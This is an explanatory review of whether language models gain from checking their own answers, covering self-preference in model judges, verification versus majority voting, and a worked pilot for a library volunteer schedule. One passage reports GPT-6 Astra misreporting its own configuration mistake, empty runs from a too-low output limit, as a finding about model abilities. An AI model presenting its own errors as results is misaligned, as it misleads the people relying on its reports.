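To find out whether reasoning models already check their work while solving a problem, Lu and colleagues searched the solutions of the 21 trained models for 17 phrases, such as "wait", "let me check", "reconsider" and "that's wrong". At least one of these phrases appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama3 and Qwen2.5.

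A solution counted if it contained even one match, and some matches are accidental. A plain text search for "wait" also finds "waiter", and a search for "i made" finds "Naomi made 12 cakes". Longer solutions are more likely to contain accidental matches. But if 1.5% of short solutions matched by accident, solutions 25 times as long would match only about 31% of the time, so length alone can't explain figures of 73% and 96%. The count can also miss real checks, such as when a model substitutes its answer back into an equation and writes "27 − 12 = 15, as required" without using any of the phrases.

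The more serious problem is that "wait" doesn't show whether the check that follows finds anything. The comparison also covers only four model families, and the two that use these phrases differ from the other two in many ways. A better test would compare DeepSeek's solutions to the same questions, since about a quarter of its solutions contain none of the phrases. If checking during solving reduces the benefit of filtering, filtering should help more with the solutions that lack the phrases than with the rest.

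Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured what the later checks achieve. They collected 3,427 solutions to math problems from each of eight reasoning models, including two that Lu and colleagues also tested. Another language model marked every place where the reasoning reached a possible final answer. People who reviewed 426 of these marks agreed with 94% of them. Everything after the first possible answer counted as reflection.

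More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a similar habit, in which a model keeps confirming its reasoning after giving the right answer.

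A gain of 1.4 to 3.5 points is about as much as a separate check added for many of the base models that Song and colleagues tested on school mathematics. If reasoning models get that gain before they finish answering, a second check may have little left to add. The figure may also be too low, because Kang and colleagues count a correction as reflection only if it comes after the first possible answer, which leaves out mistakes the model fixes earlier in its working.

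### Answers that resemble the model's own

Lu and colleagues also tested whether verifiers accept wrong answers more often when the solutions resemble their own. They measured how similar two models' solutions to the same problems were, using a program that converts text into numbers representing its meaning. The test covered 12 of the smaller trained models, which made 24 pairs within families and 108 across them. The more similar the two models' solutions were, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted. For pairs from different families, verifier gain fell as similarity rose, but the gains within families were too small to show a clear pattern.

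A second measure of similarity was the average log-probability that the verifier gave to each token of the solver's text. Some solvers write text that is predictable to every model, so Lu and colleagues subtracted each solver's average over all verifiers. The table shows the slopes of the fitted lines.

| Pairs | Change in false positive rate with similarity | Change in verifier gain with similarity |
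|---|---|---|
| Same family | +0.238 | +0.043 |
| Different families | +0.459 | −0.183 |

Subtracting the averages also largely rules out the solver's strength as an explanation, because it compares verifiers judging the same solver. But the gain fell only across families, and rose slightly within them. Neither test included models judging themselves, so applying the result to self-verification is an extrapolation.

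A verifier can also accept a wrong answer because it misreads the problem the same way the solver did, whether or not it wrote the answer itself. *SVSR* (2026), a study of models that reason about images and text, compared two ways of checking. Models that solved the problem again leaned strongly toward accepting the answer, while models that looked for a contradiction gave more balanced verdicts but were correct less often overall.

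Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tried to separate favoritism from poor judgment. They had models choose between their own wrong or inferior answer and a better one from another model, then replaced the model's own answer with an equally bad one from a third model. A model that chooses the replacement as often as it chose its own answer is judging the question poorly, but shows no preference for itself. Across 16 models and nine datasets, poor judgment accounted for about 90% of the apparent self-preference.

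The remaining preference was not evenly spread. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

| Model size | Probability of choosing its own wrong answer | Excess over another model's wrong answer | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 53.9% | 2.8 points | 173 |
| 7 billion | 52.8% | 10.3 points | 111 |
| 14 billion | 60.0% | 12.9 points | 70 |
| 32 billion | 67.6% | 17.1 points | 66 |
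| 72 billion | 62.0% | 19.3 points | 50 |

The excess rises with size, which fits Lu and colleagues' finding that better solvers accept more of their own errors. The excess can't come only from reaching the same wrong answer twice, because the results were similar when the third model had given the same wrong answer as the judge. But none of the Llama models showed an excess on competition mathematics, and most of the models tested were older ones without training for long reasoning. When Roytburg and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step before voting, the excess fell for some but tended to rise for Qwen.

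Other results from 2026 also vary by model and task. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between answers of nearly equal quality. Eight favored their own answers, nine favored the other model's, and three showed little preference. More capable models were not reliably fairer. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked their own answers to medical questions higher than outside judges did, and ranked answers from models in their family higher by about the same amount. Telling them who had written each answer slightly reduced the bias, so it seems to come from the text rather than from knowing the author.

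By contrast, *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) reports little or no self-preference when four models revised text to meet requirements that a program could check. According to that paper, self-preference is clearest when models rate or compare free-form writing. A program could also check the answers to all of Lu and colleagues' tasks, so self-preference may affect their results less than it affects studies of writing quality.

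Filtering works less well if a model is especially lenient toward its own *wrong* answers. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found this leniency, on average, in tests with medical images. An invented example shows how much this matters when 80% of the answers are right.

| Verifier's attitude | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80% | 30% | 11.4 points |
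| Equally lenient toward all its own answers | 90% | 40% | 10.0 points |
| More lenient toward its own errors | 90% | 60% | 5.7 points |

Accepting 10 points more of everything costs the verifier little of its gain, but accepting many more of its own errors halves it.

### Qwen before and after training

Lu and colleagues compared the base and trained versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Training for both families included GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The trained versions were more accurate at solving problems, by an average of 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. Compared with the base versions, they rejected fewer of their own right answers but accepted more of their own wrong ones, and they gained less from self-verification. Their gains from judging other families' answers rose,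 especially for Qwen3.

The gain may fall partly because the same verifier can add fewer points of accuracy when the generator is more accurate. If a verifier accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, keeping only the answers it accepts raises accuracy by 24 points when the generator is right 40% of the time, but by only 14 points when it is right 75% of the time.

This explanation is incomplete, because the trained models also accepted a larger share of their wrong answers. Either they had become more lenient in judging their own answers, or the errors that remained after training were harder to spot. Having the base and trained versions judge the same set of answers would help distinguish these explanations. If the trained version accepts fewer of the base model's errors but more of its own, the difference must come from the answers or from how the model judges its own work, rather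 than from a general decline in its ability to judge answers.

The Qwen2.5 result counts against the idea that reasoning models gain little because they have already checked their work while solving. Training also lowered Qwen2.5's self-verification gain, yet the trained versions used checking phrases in only 1–2% of solutions. Unless they check their work using different phrases, something else must have caused the drop. Checking while solving could still explain much of the Qwen3 result.

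Using the same weights to produce and check answers also doesn't make poor self-verification inevitable, since the small models that Chen and colleagues trained as judges became much more accurate at judging their own solutions. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers doesn't directly train a model to recognize when its answers are wrong.

### Is the gap already spent?

These results are consistent with the relative gap rising with pretraining compute. Song and colleagues' base models gave short answers with little room to reconsider, while Lu and colleagues' reasoning models had room to question their own work. More pretraining could make a model better able to improve its answers by checking them, and reasoning training could then teach it to do so before it finishes its first answer, leaving little for a separate check to add.

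An experiment by Kang and colleagues gives this idea some support. They trained Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on solutions cut off after the first possible answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, keeping the total number of training tokens equal. Models trained on solutions with six possible answers scored 4.05 points higher than models trained on solutions with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points, and later reflection for only 0.3. So training on many checks seems to have made the models better at producing answers. But the training solutions had all reached the right answer, and most of their later steps only repeated it, so they contained few examples of how to correct a mistake.

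A direct test would stop a reasoning model at its first possible answer and ask it to judge that answer in a new prompt. Kang and colleagues showed that a model can be stopped this way. When they inserted the marker that ends a model's reasoning, it gave the answer it had just reached more than 99.5% of the time. The model would then judge its finished answers in the same way, and an equally accurate model from another family would judge them too. The likely results depend on why the model gains little from checking itself.

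| Main cause | Own verdicts on answers cut short | Own verdicts on finished answers | Outside model's verdicts on finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has already checked | Clear gain | Little gain | Could go either way |
| The model accepts its own errors | Little gain | Little gain | Clear gain |
| The remaining errors are hard for any similar model | Little gain | Little gain | Little gain |

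If the model has already checked its answers, the gain on the shortened answers should be close to the 1.4 to 3.5 points that reflection normally adds. An effect that small would take thousands of answers to measure reliably. There could also be more than one cause, and their relative importance may vary by task.

Lu and colleagues may have underestimated the remaining gain because they discarded any solution without a final answer in the required format. A reasoning model that ran out of tokens would leave no such answer, so this rule probably removed many attempts at hard problems, where the model was most likely to be wrong.

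### Missed mistakes in 2026

Lu and colleagues tested reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters, on questions that all had short answers. On other tasks, strong reasoning models can gain a lot from checking. GPT-5, for example, filtered olympiad solutions very effectively, although most of those solutions came from other models.

On open-ended work, even the strongest models of late 2026 overlook faults that a careful check should find. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. One task was to run a pilot experiment on other models. GPT-6 Astra set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Looking at why the runs were empty would have revealed the mistake, so further checking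 could still have improved GPT-6 Astra's work, whatever checking it had already done.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a second round in which none of six recent models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. They may favor their own work, favor AI writing in general, or fail to recognize what made the human work better. The comparison that Roytburg and colleagues used could separate these explanations. If a model also prefers another model's output to the better human work, its preference isn't specifically for its own output. Failing to recognize better work would be the greater obstacle to a model picking the best of its own drafts, because a model that only favors its own style could still rank them correctly.

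## How can one tell in advance whether self-checking will help?

The type of task gives a first indication. Lu and colleagues tested nine benchmarks and found higher verifier gains on Sudoku, logical formulas (3SAT), school math problems (GSM8K) and a difficult American high-school math competition (AIME). Gains were lower on matrix multiplication, everyday knowledge, graduate-level science (GPQA) and two sets of MMLU exam questions. They conclude that logical and mathematical answers are easier to verify than answers that depend on knowledge.

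Nine benchmarks are too few to establish a general rule. The researchers noticed the two groups in their results and then looked for an explanation, and the one they found doesn't fit matrix multiplication very well. The answer format separates the groups about as well as the subject does, because four of the five tasks with low gains are multiple choice and none of the tasks with high gains are. Zhou and colleagues describe how multiple choice can cause errors when a verifier solves the question itself and compares answers. If the verifier picks a wrong option out of three, it rejects every right answer and accepts about half of the wrong ones. Asking the GPQA questions without their options would show how much the format matters.

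The formulas were also very small, with at most eight variables and eight clauses. In the example the paper prints, all six clauses contain the variable d, so setting d to true satisfies the whole formula. The high gain on this task is therefore weak evidence about formulas that are hard to solve. When models checked their own answers, gains were small on all nine benchmarks.

### Five questions about a new task

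The evidence on puzzles, plans, mathematics and facts suggests more specific questions:

1. Is there a short check that doesn't repeat the solution?
2. How many steps does the check have, and how reliable is the model at each one?
3. Is all the necessary information in the prompt?
4. Do the model's samples include right answers?
5. Are the wrong answers wrong in ways that the model can see?

Suppose a library wants a model to write its weekly volunteer schedule. The schedule covers five days with four shifts a day, and each shift needs one person. Twelve volunteers have described their availability in emails. Nobody may work more than two shifts, and someone with a key must work each day.

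This task has a short check. Writing a schedule means fitting shifts around everyone's availability, and an early choice can make a later shift impossible to fill. Checking one means comparing a shift with an email 20 times, counting shifts per person 12 times and looking for a key holder five times. Without a short check, a model often has to solve the problem again to judge an answer. Zhou and colleagues found that when GPT-4o rejected right answers to hard problems, 39.1% of its explanations contained a mistake in its own solution. In one case, it calculated a probability of 1/5 and rejected the correct answer of 1/3.

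The check has 37 steps. If the model has an independent 99% chance of getting each one right, it will accept a correct schedule 69% of the time. At 95% per step, it will accept one only 15% of the time. Some of the emails will be harder to judge, such as one that offers "most mornings, unless my daughter has swimming". The prompt should list the steps, since Bohnet and colleagues found that such instructions made a large difference when a model checked plans.

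The rules and emails are in the prompt, so the model doesn't need to recall any facts. But if only the librarian knows who has a key, the model can't check the rule about keys. A verifier with access to the library's records could look it up. *VeriHarness* (2026) points out that such access can help even when the generator had it too, because the verifier can look for evidence on one specific claim.

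The last two questions depend on what the model produces. The model should be able to detect that it has given someone three shifts, but if it misread an email while writing the schedule, it may misread the email again while checking. A small trial can show how often each kind of error occurs.

### A pilot with 200 answers

The library could take the emails from 20 past weeks, have the model write ten schedules for each week, and ask a person to mark each of the 200 schedules right or wrong. The model would then judge each schedule in a separate prompt. The table shows invented results, with weeks that had the same result grouped in one row.

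| Number of weeks | Right schedules per week | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Accuracy after filtering | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 of 10 | 7 | 1 | 87.5% | 7.5 points |
| 3 | 3 of 10 | 3 | 1 | 75% | 45 points |
| 3 | 3 of 10 | 1 | 3 | 25% | −5 points |
| 6 | 0 of 10 | 0 | 2 | 0% | 0 points |

Of the 200 schedules, 82 are right. The model accepts 68 of these and 32 of the 118 wrong ones, so its false negative rate is 17% and its false positive rate is 27%. Pooling all the weeks gives a precision of 68% and an apparent gain of 27 points. But the library needs a schedule every week, so the relevant figure is the average gain within weeks, which is only 9 points.

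The uncertainty should also come from differences between weeks, because schedules for the same week tend to succeed or fail together. The 20 weekly gains have a standard deviation of 16.2 points, which gives a 95% interval of

9 ± 2.09 × 16.2 / √20 = 9 ± 7.6 points

The true gain could therefore be anywhere from about 1 to 17 points. Filtering probably helps, but the library would need more weeks of data to know whether it is worth the cost.

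A sound verifier would have reached 70%, because 14 of the 20 weeks had at least one right schedule among the ten attempts. No filter could have helped in the other six weeks. The model might still be able to solve those weeks, since even with a 26% chance of success on each attempt, it would fail all ten about 5% of the time.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends having both people and the model judge a similar set of answers, and using confidence intervals that account for the set's size. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that error rates measured on one model's answers may not apply to another's, so the library should repeat the pilot if it changes models.

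Zhou and colleagues tested whether a pilot test can guide the choice of model. On half of the problems, they measured how well a verifier judged answers from three sizes of Gemma 2. They picked the size whose answers the verifier judged with the highest balanced accuracy, then tested that choice on the other half. With Qwen3-32B as the verifier, they chose the 2-billion-parameter model for easy problems, the 9-billion for medium and the 27-billion for hard. Each choice gave a good balance of accuracy and compute. The experiment didn't test self-verification, but the same measurement applies to it.

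### Harder problems and stronger generators

How many errors a verifier catches can depend heavily on which model generated the answers. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical answers from Llama-3.1 8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Weaker models more often contradicted themselves or made arithmetic mistakes. In one solution, Llama-3.1 8B correctly said that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, then counted that case as even. Stronger models' wrong solutions were more often consistent throughout. For example, a solution might overlook a case at the start and reason correctly from there.

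Verifiers accepted more right answers on easier problems. Most showed no clear trend in how many wrong answers they caught, though two reasoning models caught more on easier problems. Gains were at most about 10 points on very easy or very hard problems. A pilot should therefore use the same mix of problems as the real task.

Zhou and colleagues also estimated difficulty without an answer key, from how much eight sampled answers disagreed:

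difficulty = entropy of the answers / log 8

The difficulty is 0 if all eight answers agree and 1 if all differ. If one answer appears four times, another twice and two others once each, the difficulty is 0.58. This measure can help sort new questions, but a question also gets a difficulty of 0 when the model gives the same wrong answer eight times. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that neither agreement nor the entropy of a model's token probabilities could identify the science problems on which majority voting lowers accuracy.

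### Spending the same compute on a vote

Even a real gain may cost more than it is worth. Where answers are numbers or short phrases, the main alternative is a majority vote among more answers. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared the two methods using the formula

cost = S × (1 + λV)

where S is the number of solutions, V is the number of checks per solution, and λ is the length of a check relative to a solution. If checks are as long as solutions, checking eight solutions four times each costs as much as drawing 40 solutions. The fair comparison is then a vote among 40.

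| Model and test | Verifier | Compute needed to match voting | Largest improvement reported | Compute for that improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, MATH | trained to check | 8 times | 3.8% | 128 times |
| Qwen-2.5 7B, MATH | trained to check | 64 times | 5.4% | 512 times |
| Llama-3.3 70B, MATH | same model, prompted | 4 times | 1.7% | 64 times |
| Llama-3.3 70B, GPQA | same model, prompted | not given | 2.5% | 256 times |
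| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | same model, prompted | 4 times | 2.5% | 16 times |

Voting was better at low budgets in every case. The improvements from prompting alone are uncertain because the tests used only 128 MATH problems and 64 GPQA questions, so the gains of 1.7% and 2.5% amount to about two problems each. The trained verifiers learned from checks that GPT-4o wrote with access to the reference solutions. They helped most on hard problems, improving on voting by up to 30% in relative terms on the hardest level of MATH.

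Checking can still achieve results that voting can't, however much compute voting uses. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 200 answers to each question and check each answer up to 50 times. When the top-scoring answers were nearly tied, the model compared them in pairs. The table shows the number of questions answered correctly on each test, including two tests from the LiveBench benchmark.

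| Method | AIME 2024 (15 questions) | MATH (500) | LiveBench math (200) | LiveBench reasoning (140) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 426 | 104 | 63 |
| Vote among 200 | 4 | 460 | 118 | 75 |
| Vote among 1,000 | 3 | 460 | 120 | 73 |
| 200 answers, same model checks | 8 | 467 | 135 | 97 |
| 200 answers, smaller model checks | 7 | 456 | 119 | 84 |

Having the same model do all the checking cost about $650 per question, or $200 when an initial round discarded weak answers. Using the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash as the verifier cut the cost to $12, roughly the price of a vote among 500 answers. At that price, checking did better than voting on AIME and the reasoning puzzles, but not on the other two tests. Each figure comes from a single run, and AIME has only 15 questions.

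Voting among 1,000 answers was hardly better than voting among 200, so more samples wouldn't have produced the same gains. On one AIME problem, 124 of the 200 answers were "1", and only one was the correct "601". Voting chose "1", but the verifier gave "601" a score of 0.98 and no other answer more than 0.76. Checking is most valuable when, as here, the right answer is present but rare.

Comparing answers with each other also mattered. Without these comparisons, checking solved 457 of the MATH problems, fewer than voting. *V1* (2026) similarly reports that comparing answers in pairs works better than scoring them one at a time with the same budget.

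This kind of checking has less to correct in newer reasoning models. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) tested three open reasoning models on 150 competition problems. When a vote among 16 answers was wrong, often none of the 16 was right, and further reasoning by the same model rarely changed the result. Weighting votes by a model's confidence doesn't seem to help much either. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tested this in 280 combinations of method, model and dataset, and none did significantly better than a plain vote.

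The library can't choose a schedule by vote, because a week may have hundreds of valid schedules and two samples will rarely be identical. For tasks with a single answer, the samples from a pilot also show how well voting would do, with almost no extra work.

### Combining other verifiers

If a pilot finds many right answers but the model can't pick them out, other models may be able to. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested Weaver, their system for doing this, on four sets of questions, with 100 answers to each question. On average, the first answer was right 68.4% of the time, and self-verification did no better, at 68.2%. (The paper gives the self-verification average as 66.9%, which doesn't match its four scores.) A majority vote reached 72.2% and Weaver reached 87.7%. Always choosing a right answer when there was one would have reached 91.9%.

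A simple average of ten highly ranked verifiers scored only 69.1%, because their quality varied widely. Weaver instead gives more weight to the reliable ones, which it identifies mostly from how often verifiers agree with each other. Suppose half of the answers are right, verifiers A and B are each correct 90% of the time, and C is correct 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, A and B agree on 82% of answers, but C agrees with each of them on only 58%. Weaver can therefore identify C as the weakest without an answer key. A "yes" from verifier A multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 9, while a "yes" from C multiplies them by only 1.5.

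Weaver also needs a few labeled questions, about 1% of the total, to estimate how many answers are right. Its main weakness is that it assumes the verifiers' errors are independent. Verifiers that make the same mistakes agree with one another, so Weaver may overrate them. Running so many verifiers also takes a lot of compute, though Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a much smaller model to imitate the verifiers' combined score and kept about 98% of the accuracy.

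### When to use a program instead

A program is a better verifier than a language model whenever someone can state the rules exactly. It takes very little compute and isn't biased toward answers that resemble its own. In the library, a short program could count shifts and find days without a key holder. Only the emails need a language model. The model could read them once and fill in a table showing which of the 12 volunteers can work each of the 20 shifts, and the librarian could correct it. A program could then check every schedule against the table. Ordinary scheduling software could also use the table to write the schedule, and the library might not need the model for anything else.

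A checking program written by a language model may be unreliable. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested 19 models on writing such programs. On average, their programs accepted 79.2% of correct solutions when the task was to call software tools, but only 27.7% on a group of tasks that depended on the state of a system. *Veritas* (2026) reports that on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks for AI agents, model-written programs erred mainly by rejecting correct solutions, while the benchmark's official programs more often accepted wrong ones. The library could use its 200 labeled schedules to test for both kinds of error before relying on a program.

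Even a sound checking program would have accepted nothing in the six weeks that had no correct schedule. But each check would take so little computation that the library could generate several hundred more schedules for those weeks.
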